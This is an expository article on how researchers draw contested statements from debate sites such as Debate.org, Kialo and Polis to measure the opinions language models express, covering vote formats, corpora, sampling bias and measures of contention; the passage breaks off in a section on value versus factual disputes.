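# Online debate sites as a source of contested statements for measuring the opinions of language models

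## Why researchers take statements from debate sites

On online debate sites, members post a claim, argue for and against it, and vote. Researchers use statements from these sites to test which opinions a large language model expresses. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and users ask them political and moral questions, among others. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) describe the worry behind much of the research, which is that a model with a political lean may subtly influence society when millions of people use it.

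Testing for such a lean requires *contested statements*, which are claims on which a stated group of people substantially disagrees. The definition specifies a group because a claim can divide American adults evenly but have no opponents in one congregation. A model's *expressed opinion* is the side it takes, or leans to, in its answers to a statement. The term implies nothing about inner belief. Röttger and colleagues similarly write of opinions "manifested in" models rather than opinions that models "have".

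### How a measurement works

The researcher shows the model a statement, elicits an answer, and identifies the answer's *stance* towards the statement, which can be for, against or neutral. Studies differ most in how they elicit the answer.

Many studies use a forced choice. The prompt asks for the model's opinion on a statement such as "The rich are too highly taxed", lists four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and tells the model to pick exactly one. Researchers then match the answer to a label. Ratings work in much the same way on a finer scale. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses the digits 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and takes the stance from the probabilities that the model assigns to those digits as the start of its answer. Scales are known to be prone to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with an item whatever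 its content, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects free-text answers as well as ratings on a five-point scale.

Free-text answers are closer to how people ordinarily use models, but they are harder to score. Röttger and colleagues asked models to write a blog post or an opinion piece on a statement, then had GPT-4 label each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99% of the texts from one model and all of the texts from the other. So automatic scoring can work, at least where the prompt asks for a clear stance, as theirs did. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) replaces survey items with open-ended requests that imitate prompts in real chat logs.

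The format also determines how an answer that takes no side is handled. A model may give a *refusal*, declining to engage with the statement, or a *moderated answer*, engaging with it but disclaiming any opinion or setting out both sides. Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) give an example of a moderated answer in *AI in the Gray*. When told to pick one of four options on whether protectionism is sometimes necessary, gpt-3.5-turbo answered that it had no personal opinions and then summarised what economists say on each side. A strict forced choice allows neither kind of answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinions must still choose an option, which the researcher then records as a preference. Forced choice is common nonetheless. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had put one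 well-known political questionnaire to language models, and 10 of them forced a choice.

### Questionnaires and their limits

The choice of statements matters as much as the format. A model's agreement with a claim that nearly everyone accepts is little evidence of which way the model leans. If most of the claims concern economics, the study measures economic opinions, even if its title suggests a broader scope.

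Most researchers have taken their statements from fixed questionnaires. Some use national and international opinion surveys, such as the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes survey. Others use voting-advice applications, which match voters with parties. Twelve studies used the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 one-sentence propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The test scores respondents on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. According to its website, it applies to all democracies. Röttger and colleagues count 14 propositions on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion.

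A fixed list is short and comes with its own scoring, and teams that use the same one can compare results. But with five propositions on religion, one unstable answer is a fifth of the evidence on that subject. Answers are often unstable, and *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists prompt wording, label order and model version among the things that shift a measured position. The questionnaires also vary in quality. Critics have faulted the Political Compass for possible bias and for a lack of theoretical grounding, and Röttger and colleagues think many of the alternatives are worse. They note that several studies used a political test from a website that also offers a quiz on which Greek god the reader most resembles.

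Debate sites have far more statements than questionnaires do. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, a study of how people's beliefs relate to one another, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used 59,986 different debate titles from a single site, nearly a thousand times the number of statements in the Political Compass. They used the site because surveys tend to cover a few specific issues and do not scale to the full range of people's beliefs. Members of a debate site also choose the subjects themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat the debates on one such site as a proxy for what people collectively consider controversial. The votes on each statement offer some evidence that people disagree about it.

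On that last point, a good opinion survey is still the stronger source, because the pollster knows who answered and which population they represent. Debate sites offer a broader range of statements but lack that information. Whether the breadth makes up for the lack depends a good deal on the site.

### The kinds of debate site

Debate.org, which closed in 2022, was the largest source for research and hosted two formats. In its formal debates, two members took opposite sides of a claim, such as "Preschool is a waste of time", and argued in turn over one to five rounds. Other members then voted, mainly on which debater had done better. DebateArt hosts similar one-against-one debates. According to *Debatrix* (2024), its voters can compare the debaters on argument, sources, legibility and conduct.

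Debate.org's other format was the opinion poll, in which a member asked a question and anyone could answer yes or no with a short explanation. One poll asked "Should animal hunting be banned?" The copy collected for *PAKT* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2024) has 409 answers, about 46% in favour of a ban and 54% against. Such a poll looks much more like a survey question than a formal debate does, although the respondents decided for themselves whether to take part.

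Kialo, which opened in 2017 and is still running, arranges arguments as a tree. Members attach claims for and against a thesis at the top, and can then attach further claims for and against each of those. One thesis is that people are entitled to choose the time and manner of their own death, and should be given the means to do so. Moderators check that each contribution is relevant and does not repeat an earlier one, so the text is tidier than on most forums. Ghafouri and colleagues collected about 2,900 popular discussions and found a median of 52 arguments in each.

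CreateDebate is closer to an ordinary forum. Anyone can join a thread at any point, and members vote individual posts up or down. For example, in a thread on legalising cannabis, dozens of people might post on either side, and each post would collect its own points.

Polis is a related tool, though not a debate site in the usual sense. Participants in a consultation submit short statements, and the others mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to one another. Participants therefore vote on the statement itself, which is what a researcher looking for contested statements would want. Users of the debate sites often vote on something else, such as a debater's performance or a single post.

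### Debate.org and its corpora

Phillip and Crystal Ferreira founded Debate.org in the summer of 2007 out of a passion for politics and debate, according to the site's own account, which is reproduced in its entry on Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates the bias of news sources. Plenz and colleagues say the site ran from October 2007 to June 2022, when it closed for lack of activity. By then it had 81,800 debates and about 53,000 registered users.

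Only a handful of crawls, or automatic copies of the site's pages, survive for research. The earliest that Plenz and colleagues could find dates from 2017 and supplied data to args.me, a search engine for arguments. It included only the text of formal debates, without user profiles. Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie of Cornell University then released the corpus that most later work uses. They described a first version in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018) and a larger one in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (2019). Shortly before the site shut down, Plenz and colleagues made their own crawl to collect the opinion polls, which earlier crawls had left out.

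| Crawl | Items | Votes or answers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| args.me, 2017 | 28,045 debates | none | none |
| Durmus and Cardie, 2018 | 67,315 debates | 198,759 votes | 36,294 |
| Durmus and Cardie, 2019 | 78,376 debates | 199,210 votes | 45,348 |
| Plenz and colleagues, 2024 | 140 poll questions | 24,646 answers | profiles for 7,001 answers |

Sources differ slightly on the figures for the 2019 corpus. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, count 195,724 votes in the same 78,376 debates, a difference of less than 2%. Durmus and Cardie put the last debates in November 2017, while *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) has the data running to September 2018. These discrepancies matter less than the small number of votes per debate. On either count the average is about two and a half, which is very little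 evidence of how opinion divides. The poll questions in the crawl by Plenz and colleagues average about 176 answers each, partly because the team took only questions with at least 25.

Durmus and Cardie built their corpus to study what persuades people, not to collect contested statements. In particular, they wanted to know whether a voter's existing beliefs or a debater's language better predicts whom the voter will find convincing. In their 2018 experiments, beliefs were the better predictor. The corpus therefore includes the full text of the debates, detailed votes on each debater, and profiles in which users could give their age, religion, politics and position on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty. The titles mattered less, and members wrote them as they pleased. Some are clear claims, while others, such as "A Debate On The Electoral College", only name a subject.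 The 23 categories include music and movies as well as politics and religion, and Lee and colleagues found a debate on whether Batman could beat Spiderman in a fight.

Researchers also use the Internet Argument Corpus, which a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, assembled to study political argument online. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) reports that the first version has 390,704 posts in 11,800 discussions, all from the forum 4forums.com. According to UC Santa Cruz, the second version has 414,000 posts from 4forums, 65,000 from ConvinceMe and a sample of 3,000 from CreateDebate, with labels for topic and stance. *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020) counts about 16,000 debates in it. Less than 1% of the second version's posts come from CreateDebate, so the corpus is a poor guide to that site.

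Researchers still use debates from Debate.org, although the site has closed. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) turns 5,376 of its debates on politics and economics into conversations with language models. But the corpus predates the COVID-19 pandemic and ChatGPT, and some claims that divided members in 2009 may divide hardly anyone now.

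### From website to test set

To use statements from a debate site, a researcher has to collect them, filter them by their votes, clean them, decide what to do about sensitive ones, and present the rest to a model.

Researchers collect statements by crawling a live site, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with Kialo, or by downloading an existing corpus, which is now the only option for debate.org. They usually start filtering with a *minimum-vote filter*, which keeps only items with at least a set number of votes. To find contested statements, they can add a *balance filter*, which keeps only items whose larger side has no more than a set share of the votes. Studies of persuasion often need a *margin filter*, which keeps only debates with a clear winner, so the resulting datasets are poorly suited to finding evenly split statements.

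Researchers clean debate titles so that each is a statement a person or a model could agree or disagree with. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* used GPT-4 to filter out titles such as "Batman or Superman", which compare things without making a claim. Rescala and colleagues rewrote titles by hand, changing "A Debate On The Electoral College" to "The electoral college should remain unchanged."

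Researchers need to decide separately how to handle sensitive content, which can mean statements on charged subjects, statements in offensive wording, or statements that expose personal data. A rule aimed at one of these can easily remove the others. For instance, dropping every item that mentions abortion would remove some abuse, but also many of the most contested statements on the site.

In the last step, researchers give the statements to the model in one of the formats described above. Rescala and colleagues ask the model to predict how a person with a given background would vote, so they do not measure the opinion the model itself expresses. Ghafouri and colleagues do measure it, though they do not filter the statements by votes. They add a question mark to about 2,800 Kialo theses, send them to seven models, and sort the answers into three groups: plain yes or no, moderated but favouring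 a side, and moderated without favouring a side. *MillStone* (2025) does something similar with ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica site that has summaries of 107 public controversies instead of members' debates. It uses a language model to reword each question neutrally, then tests five models with and without arguments for the two sides.

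## What a vote records and who casts it

Many votes on debate sites judge a debater, a post or a single argument, so researchers who treat every vote as an opinion on the claim will record some voters as holding the opposite of their actual view.

### The Debate.org voting form

After a formal debate on Debate.org, voters filled in a form about the two debaters, Pro, who defended the claim, and Con, who opposed it. Durmus and Cardie describe six questions. Two were about which side the voter agreed with before and after the debate. The other four were about which debater behaved better, had better spelling and grammar, made more convincing arguments and used more reliable sources. Voters could answer any question with a tie. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) also counts six criteria, while Lee and colleagues count seven items. The seventh is probably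 the point total, which follows from the other answers.

The site picked the winner by points. According to Durmus and Cardie, a voter could give a debater 3 points for convincing arguments, 2 for reliable sources, 1 for conduct, and 1 for spelling and grammar. No points were given for agreement, so a voter who thought the claim was plainly false could still give all seven points to the member who had defended it.

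The four scored questions measure how well someone debated under the site's conventions, which can shift the debate away from whether its claim is true. According to *Official Guide to Debating and Tournaments*, a handbook for members by Bsh1 and Zaradi, one debater may carry the whole burden of proof. The opponent then only has to refute that debater's arguments, and can win without giving any reason to think the claim false. Con can also propose a "counter-plan". If Pro argues that the United States should adopt fracking, Con may reply that solar power would meet the same need with less environmental risk. A voter who finds Con more convincing may still prefer fracking to doing nothing.

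Voters' opinions also affect the scored questions. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict the winner on points in 1,635 debates. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 57% of the time, and a model that used features of the debaters' language was right 60% of the time. A model that used only the similarity between debaters and voters in their opinions, religion, politics and background was right almost 63% of the time, so voters apparently gave some credit to debaters who were like them. Voters also often disagreed about who had argued well. Rescala and colleagues found that a single vote on the more convincing side matched the majority in its debate about 61% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among Pro, Con and tie. A performance vote is therefore a noisy measure of debating skill with some opinion mixed in, and a researcher can't easily separate the two.

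### A debate won by the unpopular side

Suppose ten members vote on the debate "Preschool is a waste of time". The title is real, but the votes below are invented.

| Question | Points per vote | Pro | Con | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with before the debate | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Agreed with after the debate | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| More convincing arguments | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| More reliable sources | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
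| Better conduct | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Better spelling and grammar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Pro wins by 33 points to 10, but seven of the ten voters reject the claim that preschool is a waste of time, even after reading Pro's case for it. A researcher who looked only at the winner would wrongly record that members agree with the claim. The row on convincing arguments would lead to the same error, since Pro has 75% of the vote there once ties are excluded. If a language model disagreed with the claim, the researcher would report that the model disagreed with the voters, when it had sided with most of them.

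Counting the voters who changed their minds doesn't show which side had the majority. Durmus and Cardie mention this as a second way to pick a winner: the side that convinced more voters to switch wins. Pro gained two voters in the example and Con gained none, so Pro wins again. Intelligence Squared, which holds live debates before an audience, uses a similar rule. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", which the side in favour won because its share of the audience rose by 20 percentage points, against 5 for the other side. A debater who had just won a debate on immigration under such a rule still called it deeply flawed in a post on Econlib, an economics website. A side that starts with no supporters has none to lose, so the rule favours unpopular positions.

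The two stance questions can also lead to different conclusions. In the example, 90% of voters side with Con before the debate and 70% after it. A balance filter with a limit of 75% would drop the statement based on the first figure but keep it based on the second. The "before" answer is closer to what a pollster would get, because people who answer a survey haven't usually just read several rounds of argument. But voters gave both answers on one form after the debate, so the "before" answer relies on memory.

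The answer voters give after a debate also doesn't show what they conclude from the arguments alone. Durmus and Cardie studied voters who changed their stance in debates on religion between debaters with different religious views. Always guessing the more common outcome correctly identified which debater had persuaded the voter in 56% of cases. Predictions based only on which debater shared the voter's religious views were correct in 65%.

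### Polls, points and impact ratings

Nobody was competing in Debate.org's opinion polls, so a yes or no was a stance on the question itself rather than a judgment of debating performance. But the polls had no neutral option, and undecided members had to pick a side or stay away. People with strong views were probably also more willing to make the effort of writing out their reasons.

Members also recorded opinions in their profiles, where they could choose for, against, no opinion, undecided or not saying on each of 48 "big issues". These answers are the closest thing on the site to survey responses, since members gave them outside any debate and had several ways to avoid taking a side. But the site's editors chose the issues, and many are bare topics such as abortion, so it takes some guessing to know what a member who is "pro" would allow.

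Readers vote on Kialo by rating a claim's impact. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2019) describes the scale, which has five steps from none to very high. Under the thesis that everyone should be vegan, for example, a reader might give a low rating to the claim that cows are intelligent, either because they think cows are not intelligent or because they think cows' intelligence has no bearing on what people should eat. Only the first reason is a disagreement with the claim. The thesis has no claim above it to affect, so a vote on it comes closer to an opinion on the statement.

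An average rating in the middle of the scale can mean that readers are deeply divided or that they have no strong feelings about the statement. If half choose the lowest rating and half the highest, the average is the same as if everyone had chosen the middle, so a researcher who wants contested statements from Kialo needs the full spread of ratings. An account speaking for Kialo conceded in an online discussion that showing the average "isn't ideal" and said the site planned to show how people with different perspectives vote.

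CreateDebate adds up the points on each side's posts into a score, which looks like a vote share but depends heavily on how many posts there are for each side. A side with thirty posts of two points each scores 60, more than a side with a single post that fifty people liked. Members can also vote for a joke or a well-made point from a side they oppose.

DebateArt has the strictest voting of the debate sites. According to *Debatrix*, voters must explain their decisions in detail, and experienced moderators supervise the votes. This should make the votes better judgements of debating, but it doesn't make them better evidence of opinion and may make them worse. If moderators succeed in stopping people from voting for whichever side they already agree with, the votes won't show which side that is.

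On Polis, people vote on the statements themselves, but a pass is hard to interpret. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) shows an interface with a button labelled "Pass/Unsure". People who have no settled view and people who would rather not answer can both choose it, so a researcher can't treat every pass as a neutral stance. Organisers usually write some "seed statements" to start the discussion, and moderators check that new statements are relevant, not abusive and different enough from existing ones.

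The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, counts anyone who votes on at least one statement in a consultation as a voter. Its map of opinion groups includes only people who have voted on at least seven statements, or on all those available at the time if there were fewer, so percentages for the groups and for all voters have different denominators. People who have already left a consultation also don't see statements submitted later.

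### From votes to belief statements

Lee and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to treat Debate.org votes as opinions. They screened the debate titles with GPT-4, took each voter's answer to the question about which side they agreed with after the debate, and dropped the ties. They then combined each answer with its title, so a vote for Pro on "Abortion is morally justified" became "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified", and a vote for Con became the same sentence with "disagree". They also counted the debaters as voters, reasoning that each had supported a side. The resulting dataset covers 40,280 users. The paper gives the number of votes as 192,307 in its methods section and 197,306 in its results section.

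Lee and colleagues trained a language model to place belief statements in a 768-dimensional space so that statements the same people endorsed were close together. They placed each user at the average position of that user's known beliefs. To predict a user's stance on a new debate, they measured whether the user was nearer to the "agree" or the "disagree" statement.

The predictions were right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the side that was more common overall and about 57% for the language model before it was trained on any votes. When the two options were about equally far from the user, the predictions were no better than a coin toss, but when one was about two and a half times as far away as the other, users nearly always chose the closer one. So the votes contain information about what people believe, but only a modest amount for a typical user and debate.

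Dropping ties suited this purpose, but it makes vote shares misleading because it hides indifference. If a debate gets four votes for Pro, four for Con and twelve ties, dropping the ties leaves an even split among eight people, although most voters had no preference.

Counting debaters matters more, because every debate has exactly one on each side, which pulls every vote share towards 50%. If both debaters were counted in all 65,861 debates in the final set, they would account for about 132,000 of the 192,307 votes, more than two-thirds. If two people vote on a debate and both side with Con, Con's vote share is 100% without the debaters and 75% with them. With few voters, a claim that nobody in the audience supports can look contested because one member was willing to defend it.

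A member who argues a side may not believe it, since people sometimes debate for practice. Bsh1 and Zaradi's handbook covers assigning debaters to Pro and Con in tournaments. Anyone reusing the dataset to find contested statements should go back to the original votes and leave the debaters out.

### Who votes

The voters on Debate.org were self-selected. People joined because they liked debating, then chose which debates to read and vote on. A debate about chess openings mostly attracts people who play chess.

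Researchers know little about who these people were. Members gave their personal details voluntarily, and *Argument from Old Man's View* warns that the details are not available for everyone and not fully reliable. Rescala and colleagues report that most of the demographic data is missing. Even for the animal-hunting poll, which had 409 answers, Plenz and colleagues had information on the political ideology of only 17 respondents.

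The profiles that exist show that a site can look balanced on party politics and still be far from the public on other subjects, such as religion. The data used in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,776 users who called themselves Republicans and 1,735 who called themselves Democrats. Durmus and Cardie analysed 1,501 users who had described themselves as either Christian or atheist and had answered the big issues. About 53% were Christians and 47% atheists. In Pew's 2014 survey of religion in the United States, about 71% of adults were Christians and 3% were atheists. A claim such as "God exists" would probably divide those 1,501 users almost evenly, but American adults very unevenly.

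Lee and colleagues describe the data as centred on the United States, and the debates are in English. A near-even vote on gun control is weak evidence of opinion in Japan, or even in Britain.

A minority of members also did most of the voting. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* reports that the 40,280 users in Lee and colleagues' data averaged 4.8 belief statements each (standard deviation 21.9). The 5,775 users with at least five statements (14% of users) supplied 119,198 of the 192,307 statements (62%). The site's vote shares therefore depend heavily on the tastes and opinions of a few thousand active users, some of whom must have voted on many similar claims.

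Polis consultations can reach a more clearly defined public, because organisers often invite the residents of one place. In 2018 about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, or about 3%, took part in a consultation on how to improve the area. Small and colleagues consider this rate very high, since they would expect 0.1% to 0.3% of a town that size to take part in such an exercise. The participants were still volunteers, who may care more about local issues than their neighbours do.

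Voters may also influence one another. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave a single up-vote to 4,049 of 101,281 new comments and a single down-vote to 1,942, and left the rest alone. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and cast 308,515 votes. The first viewer of a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. Comments given an artificial up-vote ended with scores about 25% higher on average. The artificial down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users offset them with up-votes. The effect of the up-votes appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in some other categories, such as economics and general news.

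CreateDebate's points work in almost the same way as the votes in that experiment, so an early lead there is likely to attract more points. Kialo's displayed averages could have a similar effect. It is less clear how far the result applies to Debate.org, where a vote for Pro is also a vote against Con, so the difference between up-votes and down-votes has no clear counterpart. Voters may also have held their opinion on abortion for years, while few readers have a settled view of a stranger's comment before they see it.

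The average debate drew only two or three votes, so voters often had no crowd to follow. Personal ties may have mattered more. Durmus and Cardie found that debaters' places in the site's network of comments and votes predicted 63% of winners, compared with 57% for the simple guess. Well-connected members may have been better debaters, or their friends may have turned up to vote.

### The vote share as a yardstick

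Studies that compare models with people usually rely on surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys of American adults. It compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options with the distribution of answers from the public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. This comparison identified groups whose views the models reflected poorly, such as people over 65 and widowed people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison by country with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys.

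Using a debate site's vote share in the same way depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others. For example, they are needed to conclude that a model disagrees with most of the public because it accepts a claim that 70% of voters reject.

One assumption is that the votes record a stance on the claim. They do on Polis, in Debate.org's polls and in the two stance questions on its debate form, so researchers can meet this assumption by using these votes.

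The model must also be given the same claim that people voted on. Every respondent to a Pew survey gets a fixed question, but Bsh1 and Zaradi point out that the title of a debate may differ from the full resolution, which the debaters can set out in the opening round. Some titles do not make clear what Pro and Con stood for. Rescala and colleagues reworded one that read only "Abortion" as "Abortion should be illegal", so Pro in that debate was against abortion. Anyone who assumed the opposite would have reversed every vote. Researchers can fix this by reading carefully through a few hundred debates, but they could hardly do the same for 60,000.

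The number of votes has to be large enough for the share to mean anything, and in most Debate.org debates it is not.

The most doubtful assumption is that the voters resemble some population whose opinions the researcher wants to know. A good survey differs from a debate site in who chooses the respondents, not in the participation rate. The response rate for Pew's American panel is only about 3% after accounting for everyone who declined or dropped out along the way, about the same as the turnout in Bowling Green. But Pew draws most of its panel from a random sample of home addresses, then weights the answers so that the respondents match the adult population in age, education, race and other traits. Its samples can still be off, but researchers can estimate by how much. Debate.org has no list of people it might have asked and no reliable record of who answered.

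Statisticians can sometimes correct a badly skewed sample, but Debate.org provides almost none of the data they would need. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) polled Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. Although 93% of the respondents were men, adjusting for the make-up of the electorate produced estimates in line with those of leading pollsters. The researchers knew each respondent's sex, age, education, state and past vote, and had hundreds of thousands of responses to the same few questions. Debate.org has a handful of votes on each of tens of thousands of claims, mostly from people whose details are missing.

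In Lee and colleagues' space of beliefs, support for abortion rights sits close to support for gay marriage, and the groups of users who hold opposing views on such issues line up with party. They compare this with a 2019 Gallup poll in which 73% of American liberals and 23% of conservatives found abortion morally acceptable, while 81% and 45% said the same of gay and lesbian relations. The site seems to reproduce which opinions go together among Americans, but this doesn't show that it reproduces how many people hold each one. Vote shares depend on those numbers, so a site with twice the country's proportion of atheists could have quite different vote shares even if the links between beliefs were the same.

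These links might still be useful for testing whether a model that supports one position also supports the others that people usually hold with it. This would require only enough liberals and atheists on the site, not a representative share of each.

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a model should match the public. A company might want its model to give no opinion on abortion, or to follow the evidence on vaccines where many people do not. Researchers who want to compare a model with people on debate-site statements would do better to put the site's wording to their own probability sample than to use the site's votes.

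## When a statement counts as contested

Even when votes record a stance on the claim itself, a researcher has to decide which voters to count and how divided they must be for a statement to count as contested. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9% of UK voters chose to leave, but 95.9% of voters in Gibraltar chose to remain. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, use cases like this to argue that the level of disagreement is defined only for a particular population.

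People also have to disagree about the statement itself, not just its topic. For *Quantifying Qualitative Data for Understanding Controversial Issues*, Wojatzki, Mohammad and colleagues had 69 people write assertions about 16 divisive issues in the United States, then collected about 45 judgements of each assertion. On every issue, the assertions that most people accepted outnumbered both those that most people rejected and those that split them. For instance, participants widely agreed that "Drug abuse can kill", which someone had written about legalising marijuana. The average gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing was 27 percentage points for assertions on vegetarianism, the most divisive issue, and 52 points for climate change. So a researcher who collects every statement on a controversial topic will include many that hardly anyone disputes.

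### Statements that only look contested

A claim that few people believe can still get a close vote. Suppose a debate on whether the Earth is flat gets 45 votes for and 50 against because members find the flat-Earth side funny. Almost none of the voters believe the claim, so the close vote is misleading. The voters' comments may show that they were joking. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions that people have rated for controversy, gives "Is the Earth flat?" as an example of a question unlikely to produce opposing opinions.

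Obscure claims are contested among only a few people. Chess players may disagree about whether the Sicilian Defence is Black's best opening, but most of the public has no stance on it, and a researcher would learn nothing about politics from a model's answer.

The debate title "Batman or Superman" is ambiguous. People who choose Batman may mean that he would win a fight or that he has better films. Voters who respond differently to such a title may be answering different questions.

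"Are there parallel universes?" is a clear question, but nobody knows the answer. Whether a question is contested depends on what people think, not on whether the evidence answers it. Half of a group might guess yes and half no, with little conviction, or nearly everyone might say they don't know.

Whether a statement is offensive is a separate question from whether it is contested. "Abortion is morally wrong" is a polite sentence on a charged subject, and it divides many populations. An insult aimed at an ethnic group might offend nearly everyone without dividing them. Sun and colleagues therefore treat harmfulness and controversy as separate dimensions. They give "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" as an example of a question that stirs strong feelings but little disagreement.

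### Measuring the split

Let p be the share of voters who agree with a statement, not counting those who took no side. The simplest measure of balance is the larger share, t = max(p, 1−p), which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. A balance filter sets an upper limit on t.

Researchers also use entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which measures how uncertain a randomly chosen voter's answer is. It is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote.

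Dori-Hacohen and colleagues start from the more intuitive question of how likely two randomly chosen people are to hold conflicting stances. If a share p of people agree and the rest disagree, the probability is 2p(1−p), because either person could be the one who agrees. Its maximum is one half, so they divide by that to get a score from 0 to 1, which they call contention. For two sides, the score is 4p(1−p), the form Rystrøm (2023) gives in *Apolitical Intelligence?*.

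| Split | Larger share t | Entropy H (bits) | Chance that two voters disagree | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 48% | 0.96 |
| 70/30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 80/20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 32% | 0.64 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 18% | 0.36 |

These measures all rank two-sided statements in the same order, since each depends only on how far p is from one half. But entropy falls slowly at first as the vote moves away from an even split. A 70/30 split still has 88% of the maximum entropy, although one side has more than twice as many voters as the other. "High entropy" is therefore vague unless the researcher gives the cutoff as a vote share.

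The choice of measure matters more when some voters take no side. In the earlier example of four votes for Pro, four for Con and twelve ties, contention is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the researcher counts the undecided voters as conflicting with nobody, and 1 if the researcher drops them. Entropy treats a tie as a third answer and comes to 1.37 bits, or 86% of the maximum for three answers. Contention is the better measure here, because twelve people without a preference aren't in a dispute. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found a similar effect in the 2016 US presidential election. Contention between Trump and Clinton was 0.89 among people who voted but only 0.31 among all eligible voters, about 41% of whom didn't vote.

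Entropy can also mislead when a question has many options. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 107 topics for testing whether language models role-playing particular people change their opinions as those people do. Chuang and colleagues took the topics mainly from international surveys and kept those with high response entropy among US participants. One survey question, about the country's most important problem, had ten possible answers. They turned the two most popular into separate statements, one naming international affairs (chosen by 36%) and the other naming economic problems (chosen by 20%). If everyone who picked another answer would reject the statement about economic problems, it splits people 80/20. The question had high entropy because the answers were spread over many options, not because people were evenly divided on each one.

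### What an even split can hide

The invented votes below come from two groups of 100 people. In every row, exactly half of the people who took a side agreed with the statement.

| Pattern | Group A: agree / disagree / pass | Group B: agree / disagree / pass | Contention within each group | Contention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed camps | 90 / 10 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Divided groups | 50 / 50 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
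| Mostly passes | 10 / 10 / 80 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the groups are Democrats and Republicans, a model that agrees with the statement in the first row shares the view of most Democrats or most Republicans. Agreeing with the statement in the second row doesn't indicate a party, although that statement may divide people by age or religion. A study of partisan lean therefore needs statements of the first type. The overall vote share isn't enough to identify them, but Polis can because it groups participants by how they vote. On Debate.org, a researcher would have to rely on profiles, which are missing for most voters.

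Some cases are mixed. Rystrøm suggests that Democrats see gay marriage as uncontroversially good, while Republicans may find it more contentious. A statement about gay marriage might then be contested among Republicans and in the country as a whole, but not among Democrats.

Passes help distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one, as in the third row. If many members of only one group pass, they may not care about the subject or may find the wording unclear or loaded, so the statement is worth rereading before dropping it.

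None of these measures shows how much the disagreement matters to people. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues compare Brexit with "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a dress that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold. An online poll about the dress had a contention of 0.88, close to Brexit's 1.00. They propose importance as a second dimension of controversy and illustrate it with data from ISideWith, a website that matches users with US candidates. Users were closely divided on incentives for alternative-fuel trucks but rated the issue as unimportant. Gun control and abortion scored high on both contention and importance. A debate site's vote totals are a poor substitute for importance ratings, since members also vote in large numbers on debates that are merely entertaining.

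### Disputes over values and over settled facts

The topics in the DEBATE benchmark include "Euthanasia can be justified" and "The United States has the highest federal income tax rate of any Western country." Americans may disagree about both, but for different reasons, because the first is a moral judgment and the second is a factual claim.

People who disagree about euthanasia may know the same facts but differ over how much weight to give to suffering, personal choice and the protection of life. An even vote shows that they want different things, and no expert can show that half of them are mistaken. A model that takes a side expresses an opinion on a question that divides its users.

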